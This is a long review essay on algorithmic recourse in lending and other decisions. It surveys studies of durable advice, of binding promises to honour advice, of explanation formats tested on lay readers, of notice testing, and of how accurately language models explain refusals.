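*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to give advice that stays valid over several rounds of applications. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. One program learns which score people should aim for, and another learns which changes would help them reach it most easily. In the paper's simulation, people can fail to complete a change, put off reapplying or give up,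 and they give up more often after repeated refusals or when the advice is demanding.

The researchers measure reliability, the share of people who got accepted among those who followed the advice and reapplied. They also measure feasibility, the share of advised people who manage to complete the change and reapply. When people aimed for the last cut-off, reliability was only about 40 percent. Adding a fixed margin raised reliability but made the advice harder to follow. The learned targets balanced the two better, and the full method did best in all four main settings.

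Advice that had to last five rounds was harder to carry out than equally reliable advice for one round. Ceccon and colleagues describe the validity period as guaranteed, but they measure an average success rate in a simulation and acknowledge that they can't prove the program will find a good solution. If the program learned on real applicants, the first ones would receive poor advice, so they suggest training it on past records.

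Repeated rounds of selection can also entrench an early lead. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments*, model a decision-maker that bases its scoring rule on the candidates it currently ranks highest, so the people selected first set both the standard and the direction in which others must improve. Everyone else then tries to become more like them, and the standard rises. In the basic version of the model, someone twice as far below the cut-off needs four times the effort to reach it. Gaps between candidates can persist however hard those behind work.

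These cut-offs can rise even if nobody cheats. A decision-maker may also change its model because people have learned to raise their scores without becoming less risky, and that problem calls for different remedies.

### A promise to honour the advice

Safety margins make the applicant do more to guard against uncertainty that the lender can partly control. For example, she might repay an extra 250 euros in case the lender raises the cut-off. Ganesh and colleagues, drawing on Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, describe recourse as an implicit contract under which the lender should approve her if she does what it recommends.

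A lender could make the contract explicit in its letter: "If your card utilisation is 48 percent or less when you reapply before 1 September, and your other details are no worse than today, we will approve this loan." The applicant would then know that 1,600 euros was enough. If the lender then changed its criteria, it would have to bear the cost, which gives it a reason to consider people who are already acting on its advice. Without a margin, applicants with unusual histories would also face less pressure to resemble the majority.

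The lender might be able to keep many such promises cheaply. Ganesh and colleagues note that developers often train several models that are about equally accurate before choosing one. They propose that the lender choose the one that honours the most past advice. If each model has a chance p of approving a particular person, and the models are independent, the chance that at least one of k models approves her is

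1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 60 percent, choosing among three models raises her chance to 94 percent. But the lender has to use one model for everybody, and the model that approves her may refuse someone else who followed the lender's advice. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models kept more of the advice valid, but not always all of it. It helped mostly where about half the advice would have stayed valid anyway. A contractual promise would protect her more, since the lender would have to approve her even if its new model didn't.

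The lender's main objection is likely to be risk. It may have raised its cut-off because more borrowers are defaulting, and the promise would commit it to loans it now expects to lose money on. Such a loan could also harm the applicant. Ganesh and colleagues warn that lending to people who are very unlikely to repay can be predatory. An expiry date, a limit on the loan amount, and an exception for serious new information about her finances would reduce this risk.

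Another objection is that the promise treats similar people differently. After the cut-off rises to 8.5, the lender would approve her with 8.0 and refuse a new applicant with 8.3. This seems fair if she spent 1,600 euros because of the letter and the new applicant had no promise to rely on. The unequal treatment is harder to defend when the number of places is fixed, because every place the decision-maker reserves is one that a new applicant can't get. An employer with two vacancies can't sensibly promise jobs to ten people, but it could tell them how many similar candidates succeeded last time.

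Making such promises compulsory could also backfire. The law doesn't clearly require lenders to give advice, so a lender that had to honor its advice might stop giving any, or tell everyone to aim for 38 percent. A voluntary promise avoids this, though cautious lenders may never offer one. One lender's promise also wouldn't bind other lenders. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that advice with a safety margin has the advantage of improving a person's chances with many decision-makers.

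The wording of the promise matters as much as the promise itself. An applicant who needs eight months to save 1,600 euros gains nothing from a promise that expires after six. If she changes jobs to earn more, her time in the job falls to zero, so her details no longer meet the condition "no worse than today" and the promise lapses. The lender would still have to check for side effects before writing the letter.

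## Choosing a form that lay readers understand and use

Suppose the lender has checked that card utilisation of 48 percent will get the applicant her loan. It still has to tell her this in a form she can understand and use. Researchers have tested several forms on people without technical training, but they often measured different things under similar names.

Measured understanding is how many factual questions about the decision a reader answers correctly, such as whether utilisation of 40 percent would also have been enough. Felt understanding is how well she thinks she understands the decision. Willingness to act is whether she says she would follow the advice, and success is whether she is approved after following it. A reader can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose the applicant feels sure she understands the letter but decides that 50 percent is close enough to 48.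 She repays 1,500 euros and applies again with a score of 7.8. The lender refuses her.

### Single values and ranges

In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed 252 American adults a series of loan applications that a model had refused. The model used the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. About half saw counterfactuals with single values, such as an income of $854. The others saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013. The model was certain to approve any application with every feature inside its range.

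Participants answered twelve questions with the explanation in front of them. Four questions asked which of two changes, if either, was more likely to get an application approved. Another four asked whether the model would approve a new applicant. The other four described a successful application and asked which feature, if changed slightly, was most likely to lead to a refusal.

| Average result | Single values | Ranges |
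|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Felt understanding (out of 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Predictions made with confidence (out of 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 |

Random guessing would give about 4.3 correct answers, so the people who saw single values did little better than chance. The gap between the groups reflects missing information as well as unclear wording. The questions about small changes placed one feature near the edge of its range, and nobody can work out where that edge is from a single value. The cause of the gap hardly matters to a lender choosing between the two forms, because the lender can easily supply the missing limit.

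In their comments, 45 of the 125 participants who saw single values described judging an application by how close it was to the recommended values, and one wrote of checking whether the figures were "close enough". The applicant loses her loan at 50 percent because of this mistake. Of the 127 who saw ranges, 59 checked whether each figure fell inside its range, but some of them assumed that an application inside most of the ranges was fairly likely to succeed, although only one inside all of them was certain to.

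Within each group, participants saw the explanation as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines. The layout made no clear difference to how many questions they got right, but people with number lines averaged 6.0 minutes and people with sentences averaged 8.2. A lender could add a simple chart to its letter to save readers time, but shouldn't expect it to make up for a missing limit.

People could also understand what to change without understanding why. In their comments, 69 of the 252 participants were puzzled by the values the model required. Some recommendations were to earn less or borrow more, and one participant suspected a "predatory" lender that wanted customers in debt. If a condition looks odd, a letter needs to include the reason for it as well as the figure.

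For the applicant in the example, a full set of ranges would be utilisation of 48 percent or less, no more than three recent credit applications, at least two years in her present job and an income of at least 2,400 euros. Three of these limits are her current figures. Including them would still help, because she would know not to apply for another card or change jobs in the meantime.

VanNostrand and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments relevant to wording. Bove and colleagues used a loan scenario and found that several examples of successful applications improved both measured and felt understanding more than one example did. Warren and colleagues explained decisions about drink-driving and found that people understood categories better than quantities. "Make no credit applications for six months" may therefore be easier to understand than a target for credit utilisation.

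### Following advice and making a plan

A clear recommendation can still be a bad one for the person who receives it. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested whether people could turn an explanation into a good plan. Participants acted as careers advisers to fictional college students whom an employer had rejected for an internship. Each student had up to five stars in each of four skills. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and each course added one star.

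The plan had to get the student accepted as early as possible, because the student was struggling to pay rent. Participants earned five cents for a successful plan that took two semesters and one cent for one that took three. The employer's model did not account for the rent or the timetable. In some tasks, the student could take the courses that the explanation pointed to within two semesters. In others, those courses came late in the timetable, and only one of the seven combinations that would have satisfied the employer fitted into two semesters.

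The researchers compared three forms against reason codes, here a list of the three most important skills in order. They analysed results from 100 people in each of the first two experiments and 102 in the third. In each pair of figures below, the second is for reason codes.

| Form compared with reason codes | Successful plans | Semesters needed, courses offered early | Semesters needed, courses offered late | Preferred this form to reason codes |
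|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
| Feature attributions, as a bar chart | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

Counterfactuals, which told people exactly what would work, did not significantly improve their chances compared with a ranked list of reason codes. When the timetable got in the way, counterfactuals also slowed people down. Their successful plans averaged 2.90 semesters, and since every successful plan took either two or three, only about one in ten took two. With reason codes, about half did. Most participants given a counterfactual chose the courses in it, while those given reason codes more often looked for courses that fitted the timetable.

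The loan applicant could make the same mistake. If her letter mentions only her card, she may spend eight months paying it down when waiting six months would have been enough. The lender's model has no information about how quickly she can save or how soon she needs the money.

Offering two counterfactuals raised the success rate, but it made people faster only if one of the options suited the student. On tasks in the third experiment where one option took two semesters and the other took three, people needed 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 with reason codes. When both options were slow, nearly everyone chose one of them anyway. The choice of options therefore matters more than the number, and a lender should include options with different requirements, such as one that takes money and one that takes time.

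In every experiment, about three quarters of participants preferred the alternative to reason codes, mostly because it seemed more specific or easier to use. A lender that asked its customers which letter they liked better would probably drop reason codes, even though they led to faster plans when circumstances got in the way.

But these results do not show that American refusal letters are good advice. Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the skills by how much each star counted in the employer's model. Lenders usually rank features by how far an applicant lags behind other people, which is a weaker guide to where an improvement would help most. Each star also took one course to earn, so the ranking was almost a plan. A loan applicant has no such common unit for comparing a percentage of her card limit with a year in her job.

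The averages for speed also leave out the plans that failed. In the third experiment, about 28 percent of the plans based on reason codes failed, compared with 12 percent of those based on two counterfactuals. A failed application might be worse for a student than an extra semester. The researchers also designed the awkward timetables so that following the counterfactual would take three semesters, so the experiments show that good advice can mislead people in this way, but not how often it does.

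The two forms seem to work better together. Counterfactuals show a reader changes that would reverse the decision, and a list of reasons helps her look for another if none of those suits her. Upadhyay and colleagues did not test a letter that combines them, so a lender should check that the extra length doesn't confuse people before using one.

### Letting people adjust the explanation

An interactive tool might solve the problem of unknown circumstances by letting people rule out changes they can't make. Tests of such tools often compare them with a fixed page that contains less information, so it is hard to tell whether people benefit from the control or from the extra facts. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study with 64 non-experts that removed this difference in information.

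All participants could ask for new sets of counterfactuals as often as they liked. One group could set how much each feature counted in the search and exclude features. The computer varied these settings at random for another group and kept them fixed for the rest.

Controlling the settings changed how people explored the explanations, but not how many questions they answered correctly or how satisfied they were. The group with fixed settings felt they understood the most, while the group that controlled the settings reported the most mental effort and frustration. With only about 21 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, so it is weak evidence that control is useless. The extra frustration is more concerning, because someone who has just been refused a loan may have little patience for a complicated tool.

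The participants were also exploring someone else's data, and control is most useful to people who know their own limits. Kölmel and colleagues measured understanding, so control might still make recommendations more suitable even if it doesn't teach people more about the model. A lender could get much of the benefit by asking an applicant one or two plain questions beforehand, as Budde and colleagues suggest.

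### Whether people would follow the nearest change

Most methods for finding recourse assume that people want the smallest possible change. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this with 362 Japanese workers interested in a car loan. Participants submitted 16 facts about themselves, such as their education, job title and working hours. Two weeks later, they learned that an AI system had refused their imaginary application and received five recommendations based on their details.

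The researchers included one recommendation with as few changes as possible, one with the smallest total change and three chosen at random. Participants rated each recommendation on a seven-point scale for whether it was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out. After the researchers removed recommendations that a participant could not follow, 1,738 sets of ratings remained.

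The size of the recommended change had no measurable effect on whether people found the explanation reasonable. Many distrusted very small changes. One participant, advised to go from a junior-college education to a university degree, asked "That's it?" Others accepted long lists of changes as a fair account of their own shortcomings. People were most willing to act on the smallest changes. Their willingness fell as the changes grew and then levelled off, so making an overly demanding recommendation somewhat easier may not persuade anyone.

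Participants had good reason to distrust the explanations. Each had asked for a loan worth a third of their annual income, and the imaginary lender refused anything above a quarter. The researchers took the recommendations from the profiles of people who earned enough, but left out income so that participants would react to a wider range of changes. One participant was told to work from home for two to four hours a day instead of up to two, and was right to dismiss this as "Almost same", because it would not have changed the decision.

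The ratings of reasonableness therefore reflect how convincing an explanation sounds more than what people would think of a true one. People who accepted the longer lists blamed their careers or education for a refusal that had depended only on the size of the loan relative to their income, so a lender can't treat acceptance as a sign that its explanation is correct.

Personal preferences explain people's choices better than distance does. In a pilot study, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* found that people favoured the nearest change only 64 percent of the time and the change affecting the fewest features 70 percent of the time. A second study gave 41 people realistic credit applications over two days and used each person's choices between pairs of features to estimate how hard that person found each one to change. A model that first ruled out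 unacceptable options and then chose the easiest according to these estimates predicted the favourite in 84 percent of cases.

Like distance, the other standard measures are poor guides to how lay people rate counterfactuals. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* compared seven computed measures with lay people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Only the trust score was clearly related to the overall ratings. It is high when the altered example lies much closer to real cases with the desired result than to other cases. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so it accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

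People's preferences also depended on the subject. They preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but for obesity they gave higher ratings to explanations that covered more of the important features. Combining several measures did not produce reliable predictions either. None of the three subjects was credit, so a lender can't use the study to choose a measure, but the results are a reason to test explanations on readers instead of choosing them by a computed score.

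Participants rated accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and satisfaction separately, yet a single underlying impression accounted for 74 percent of the variation in their ratings. Someone who likes an explanation will apparently also call it accurate and clear. A lender may therefore learn little more from five such questions than from asking people whether they liked the letter.

### Feeling fairly treated

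Explanations can make people feel better about a refusal even if they don't understand it any better. Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, asked 138 people to imagine that AI systems at five banks had refused them a home loan. One refusal letter gave no reason, two cited an insufficient income or bank balance, and two said the chance of approval would be higher if the applicant earned 10 percent more or borrowed 10 percent less.

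People rated the fairness of the unexplained refusal at 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Any explanation raised this by about one point on average, and advice about what to change scored 0.3 points higher than a reason alone. Participants also generally found banks that gave explanations more attractive. They thought the advice to borrow less was easier to follow than the advice to earn more, but it made the bank less attractive, probably because they had asked for the amount they needed.

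Langer and Valera did not test whether anyone understood the decisions. There was little to understand, because no model had assessed the applications and readers could not check whether 10 percent more income would have made any difference. Even so, the explanations led readers to rate the procedure 0.7 points more just. This rating was based partly on a question about whether the procedure was free of bias, although none of the letters contained any information about that.

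The effect may be smaller when people see only one letter. Each participant read all five, so the one without a reason looked bad by comparison. Langer and Valera also review earlier studies in which explanations improved people's reactions, left them unchanged or made them worse. Some sentences of explanation can clearly satisfy applicants without evidence, but it would be wrong to conclude that all of them will.

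Fairness and understanding can also improve together. In VanNostrand and colleagues' experiment, people who saw ranges answered more questions correctly and trusted the model's decisions more. But a lender can't infer one from the other. Those participants' sense of understanding and their confidence together accounted for only 24 percent of the variation in how many questions they got right.

An explanation that helps people predict a model's output can make them worse at noticing when the model is wrong. VanNostrand and colleagues attribute this finding to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who showed people how much each feature counted in a model overall. For an applicant whose file contains a mistake, spotting the error is more useful than predicting the score, so a test of understanding has to measure both abilities.

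### Evidence from real borrowers

Most participants in these experiments were volunteers paid a small amount to imagine a refusal or to advise a fictional person. They usually had instructions or practice before they started, and they were often well educated. In VanNostrand and colleagues' sample, 55 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, and in the study of mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, 78 percent had been through higher education.

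It is hard to say which way this distorts the results. Real applicants have more reason to read carefully, but they may be upset or in a hurry, and nobody trains them to read the letter. Comparisons between forms are probably more reliable than the scores. Trained readers with the explanation in front of them still got about a quarter of the questions wrong when it used ranges, so a lender should not assume that its customers will do better.

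The best evidence on real behaviour comes from a field experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers in the United States. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) studied quarterly emails telling borrowers that they could look up their FICO score, a widely used American credit score. Borrowers who got the emails made fewer late payments, and their scores rose. In a survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their score.

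Sallie Mae, the lender that sent the emails, reported that they made borrowers 65 percent more likely to view their score. According to the AEA RCT Registry, which records plans for economics experiments, some versions added that lenders use the score to judge risk, or that other borrowers were building strong finances. The emails did not explain a refusal or recommend a particular change. Homonoff and colleagues suggest that knowing the score may correct excessive optimism. Telling the loan applicant "you scored 4.8 and needed 8" might have a similar effect.

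This result is stronger than the others in one respect, since it concerns what people did with their own debts. But an experiment with 400,000 people can detect very small effects, so statistical significance alone does not show that the emails had a large effect. The borrowers could also improve their scores by paying on time, without interpreting a model. Someone who has to repay 1,600 euros or wait six months faces a harder task, and evidence from student loans can't show which letter would help her most.

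### Testing a notice before using it

A lender can find out much of this for itself before it sends a letter to customers. Suppose it has drafted the following notice for the applicant:

> We refused your loan because you owe 4,000 euros on a card with a limit of 5,000 euros, applied for credit three times in the past six months, have been in your job for two years and earn 2,400 euros a month. We would have approved it if you had owed 2,400 euros or less on the card, as long as you had made no more than three credit applications, been in your job for at least two years and earned at least 2,400 euros a month.

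The draft states the utilisation limit in euros so that the reader doesn't have to convert a percentage. The lender should write the test questions and correct answers before anyone reads the notice, and check those answers against the model. VanNostrand and colleagues' questions are a useful starting point, but some could not be answered from a single value, so readers should be able to choose "the letter doesn't say".

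| Purpose | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the facts used | How much did the lender think you owed on your card? | 4,000 euros |
| Apply the limit | Would you have got the loan if you had owed 2,500 euros and nothing else had been different? | No; the score would have been 7.8 |
| Go beyond the limit | Would you have got it if you had owed 1,000 euros and nothing else had been different? | Yes; the score would have been 10.8 |
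| Notice a small slip | You now owe 2,350 euros and nothing else has changed. You spend another 100 euros on the card. Are you still within the limit? | No; you owe 2,450 euros and would score 7.9 |
| Notice a side effect | You borrow elsewhere to bring the card down to 2,400 euros, which adds a fourth credit application. Do you still meet all the conditions? | No; the score would be 7.0 |
| Recognise what is unknown | You owe 2,400 euros but move to a new job that pays 3,000 euros. Would the lender approve you? | The letter doesn't say, though the model would give 8.2 |
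| Spot an error | Your statement for the day of the decision shows a debt of 2,250 euros. What would you do? | Tell the lender that its figure is wrong |

After each factual question, the reader should rate how sure she is of her answer. This separates people who know they are confused, and might phone the lender, from people who are confident but wrong. The confident ones are more likely to spend money on a plan that fails. Questions about willingness should come afterwards and be about a specific action, for example "Would you repay 1,600 euros in the next six months to get this loan?", followed by "What would stop you?" The lender can also ask separately whether the decision seemed fair, but should not count the answer as a measure of understanding.

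The first round can be small. The lender could ask ten people to read the notice, explain it in their own words and answer the questions aloud. If one reader in five makes a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of the ten makes it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. The ten should include people who have been refused credit, people who left school early and people reading in a second language, since volunteers on research websites are unlikely to represent them. The lender then rewrites whatever the readers misunderstood and tests the new version with different people.

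A larger test can compare the revised notice with the letter the lender uses now. Each person should see only one version, without any training, and keep it while answering. The lender needs about 80 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 80 percent correct on a question. It should set a pass mark for each question in advance, because readers can score well on average and still make a serious mistake. For instance, it might require that nine in ten readers recognise the side effect of borrowing elsewhere.

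The lender can then ask the same people to make a plan, as in Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments: "You can save 200 euros a month and want the loan as soon as possible. What will you do, and when will you apply again?" The lender enters each plan into its model and records whether it works and how long it takes. With the draft above, many readers will probably save for eight months. The lender could test a second version that adds, "We would also have approved it if you had made no credit applications in the past six months and had been in your job for two and a half years." If more readers then plan to reapply after six months, the extra sentence is worth keeping.

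A lender can't tell from a good result on paper what customers will do. If both versions of the letter meet the legal requirements, the lender can send each to a random half of the people it refuses and follow them for a year. It should count approvals among everyone who received a letter, not only among those who reapplied. Suppose 1,000 people receive each version. After the first, 200 reapply and 160 succeed. After the second, 400 reapply and 280 succeed. The success rate among people who reapply is lower with the second letter, at 70 percent compared with 80, but 120 more people get a loan. The second letter also leads to 120 failed applications instead of 40, and the lender should ask the people who failed what they thought the letter had told them to do.

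## When a language model writes the explanation

A lender that refuses thousands of people a month may want a language model to draft its letters. Readers seem to like such text. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding a language model's explanations to charts about a model's predictions raised readers' average rating of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and of their trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Those ratings don't show whether anyone who acted on the explanations would have got a different decision.

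A language model might just explain a decision made by another system, such as an agency's software that applies eligibility rules. Anyone who has the rules can then check the explanation exactly. If the language model makes the decision itself and then explains it, nobody has a rule to check the explanation against, and the only way to find out what would have changed the decision is to give the model an altered application.

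### One true reason out of several

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied language models that explain another system's decisions. The decisions came from seven rule systems. Three decide who qualifies for US food assistance, student aid and public housing, and four control access to documents and software. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of 420 invented refusals, and in most cases they were given the full rules.

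In one case, a family applying for public housing is ineligible for two reasons: its net assets exceed $100,000, and it owns a home suitable to live in. Gemma-4-12B, a small model from Google, generated an explanation that cited the correct regulation but mentioned only the asset limit. If the family brings its assets under $100,000 and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because it owns a home. The study treats the two facts as independent, but in real life selling the home could bring in money that takes the family back over the asset limit, so even an explanation that named both facts might not be enough.

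The loan formula in the running example adds up points, so a big enough improvement in one feature can make up for weaknesses in the others. Separate rules don't allow this. Call a set of facts a sufficient reason if those facts guarantee a refusal whatever else is true of the person. To get approved, she has to change at least one fact in every sufficient reason, because any reason she leaves intact still leads to a refusal. If R₁ to Rₖ are the sufficient reasons and C is the set of changeable facts that the explanation names, then changing those facts can reverse the decision exactly when

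C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to k

In the housing case, R₁ and C contain only the assets, and R₂ contains only the home. C and R₂ have nothing in common, so the explanation fails.

When a refusal has several reasons, a single reason is enough only if it shares a fact with each of the others. In one of the seven software systems, the reasons all involve the user's role, so a new role can resolve all of them. In the other six, no single true reason was enough in at least 95 percent of the possible refusals with several reasons.

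A lender can create the same problem by adding fixed rules to its score. Suppose the lender in the example also refuses anyone who has applied for credit more than twice in the past six months. The applicant has applied three times. If she pays her card down to 48 percent of its limit, she scores 8, but the rule still excludes her. She has to wait until one application stops counting. That also adds a point to her score, so she would then need to pay her card down only to 58 percent.

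Nobody knows how many real applicants are in this position. Under the housing rules, 2,204 of the 2,292 combinations of facts that lead to a refusal contain several sufficient reasons, but this figure gives rare and common combinations equal weight. As Arunkumar V points out, an American letter that keeps to the CFPB's suggested limit of four reasons can leave out a fifth that would be enough by itself for a refusal.

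### Checks that miss the problem

The study counts an explanation as giving recourse if some change to the facts it names would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. A useful check should rate such explanations above the rest. One can measure this by pairing explanations that give recourse with ones that don't and counting how often the check rates the first higher. Guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

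When a refusal had only one reason, checking whether the explanation named a true reason picked out the better explanation 93 percent of the time among the smaller models. When a refusal had several reasons, the same check did so 49 percent of the time across all 20 models. The condition above predicts this, because a true statement about one rule carries no information about the others. Among explanations that stated at least one reason in full, a person who followed the explanation would still have been refused in 37 percent of cases.

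Language models acting as judges made the same mistake when asked whether the reasons were correct. The three judges gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and they picked the better of two explanations only 56 to 62 percent of the time. When asked instead whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna was right 97 percent of the time and Gemma-4-31B 92 percent, but Qwen3.8-27B only 67 percent. To find out whether its judge is accurate enough, a lender would have to compare the judge's answers with the decision system's, and a lender that can run the decision system doesn't need the judge.

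### Stronger models and better prompts

Stronger models did much better on refusals with several reasons. The eleven small open models, which anyone can download, gave recourse in 23 to 70 percent of these cases. Four larger open models did so in 44 to 97 percent, and five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 92 to 99 percent. But every group did worse as the number of independent reasons grew.

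| Share of explanations that give recourse | Two reasons | Three reasons | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 59% | 33% | 12% |
| Small open models, asked to name every rule | 90% | 71% | 43% |
| Four open models with reasoning switched on | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| Commercial models | 99% | 98% | 84% |

With reasoning switched on, a model works through the problem before it answers. The last column covers only 34 cases, in which a person had to change 4.5 facts on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each gave recourse in 76 percent of these cases. When Arunkumar V set the three models to reason for longer, Sonnet's rate rose to 93 percent and Luna's to 88 percent, but Haiku's rose only to 78 percent.

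Asking three of the small models to tell the person exactly what would need to change, the most obvious remedy, made little difference to their results. Adding one sentence that asked for every rule that caused the refusal raised the share by 14 to 61 percentage points for every open model that had started below 90 percent. However, the small models' explanations became longer, and most of these models included more facts unrelated to the refusal. Asking for an explanation addressed to the person also helped most of the small models, mainly because it removed the limit of two to four sentences.

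The small models did best when the decision system worked out all the sufficient reasons and put them in the prompt. The three models tested this way gave recourse in 95 percent of cases on average. When the rules were withheld, as a lender might do to protect its model, all ten small open models tested named a true reason less often, but the change in how often they gave recourse ranged from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 29. The score of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, fell from 97 to 58 percent overall without the rules, and from 100 to 15 percent on the housing cases.

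These figures come from a lenient test, which an explanation passes if it names the right facts, even if it recommends the wrong values. In a stricter test, a language model listed the changes that each explanation proposed, and the decision system ran the application again with only those changes. For 13 models writing to the person, the advice worked in 8 to 56 percent of cases, although 37 to 95 percent of the explanations had passed the easier test. The prompt hadn't asked for advice, so some of the failures may be explanations that proposed no change. But when the three small models were asked for the necessary change, their advice still worked in only 17 to 21 percent of cases.

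### When the model explains its own decision

*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a language model to evaluate a loan application and write to the applicant. If the model rejects the application, it must list the main reasons and suggest "specific, doable steps" for next time. To do this well, the model would have to predict how it would respond to a different application.

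Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether seven language models could give correct counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the model's answer. The small datasets covered income, house prices and heart disease, with two to four features each. For income, the model decided from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers ran each model on every possible combination of features, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model for a counterfactual explanation of each answer and entered the altered features in a new conversation to see whether the answer changed.

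On the income data, 97 percent of the counterfactuals changed the model's answer. But most changed much more than necessary, and across all three datasets only 2.9 percent made the smallest change that would work. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 raised its size to the largest the data allowed in 46 percent of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models mostly changed too little. The share that worked on the income data fell to 36 percent, while the share that made the smallest successful change across all three datasets rose to 14.9 percent.

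The first kind of error would be a letter telling the loan applicant to clear her whole card debt of 4,000 euros when repaying 1,600 would be enough. The second would be a letter telling her to repay 250 euros, which would bring her score only to 5.3. The second is worse because she would still be refused.

Errors in arithmetic don't explain these failures, since o3 always picked the nearest of four options in a separate test. The researchers read 30 records of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning and found no attempt to predict its own answer. The model often wrote as if another model had made the decision. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 percent.

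Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, got more hopeful results with ten open models. Each model classified a text, such as by labelling a film review positive or negative, and then tried to change its own answer by editing the text as little as possible. The smallest models succeeded in 4 to 51 percent of cases and the largest in 87 to 94 percent, depending on the task and model family. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success.

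The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kalyvas and colleagues started with models of about one billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, whereas every model of known size in the 2025 study had at least 27 billion. Most of the improvement from using larger models came below 27 billion. With the basic prompt, going from 32 to 72 billion parameters changed the Qwen model's success rate by no more than two points on either task. The tasks also differ, because a model can clearly change the tone of a review by replacing "dull" with "engaging", but it can't find a numerical cut-off by choosing a stronger word. In the study of reviews, the researchers measured how much of the original text remained, not whether a smaller edit would also have worked. A loan application is more like the tables of numbers than the reviews, so the less hopeful result is the better guide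 for lenders.

A model's explanation of its own decision still contains some useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Other language models predicted what each model would decide in a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation of the original decision. The explanations closed 11 to 37 percent of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. That rate may be acceptable to someone studying a model's general behaviour, but not to the applicants who receive those explanations.

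Models are also unreliable when they list their main reasons, as American law requires lenders to do. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, had eight models choose financial advisers for 100 invented clients and name the three facts about the client that most influenced the choice. They then changed one fact at a time to see whether the choice changed. The order in which the models listed the facts correlated only weakly with the facts' measured influence (about 0.35). In 58 percent of answers, a fact the model hadn't named mattered more than at least one it had.

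The reasons a language model gives for a decision are sometimes false. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested small open models that answered quiz questions by choosing among encyclopedia entries, then explained what a rejected entry lacked. In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing information was in the entry. A similar error in a loan decision would be telling an applicant that she was refused for a missing payslip when she had sent it.

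### Letting people ask questions

A chatbot could let a refused applicant ask follow-up questions, but researchers have mostly tested such tools on people who aren't affected by the decision. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) studied 306 people using explanations in a loan task, in which they played the lender and judged whether applicants were creditworthy.

For *Explanation Navigator* (2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card before but had no training in machine learning. The participants saw explanations of why a model had given Alex, an invented applicant, a low score on a request for a higher credit limit. They usually read the explanations correctly, but when a question went beyond what an explanation showed, they usually guessed the answer without noticing. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the ones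 that had mattered most to Alex's score. Four thought a feature attribution showed which way to change a feature, and one reasoned that features with negative numbers needed to go up. An applicant who read her −2 for recent credit applications that way would apply for more credit.

Showing people more explanations didn't reliably correct these mistakes, whether on one screen or through a chatbot that answered their questions. Some participants took the extra explanations as confirmation. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a second chatbot that first explains why the current explanation can't answer the question and then shows one that can. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising what they couldn't learn from an explanation. The study didn't test whether they would make better plans after being refused themselves.

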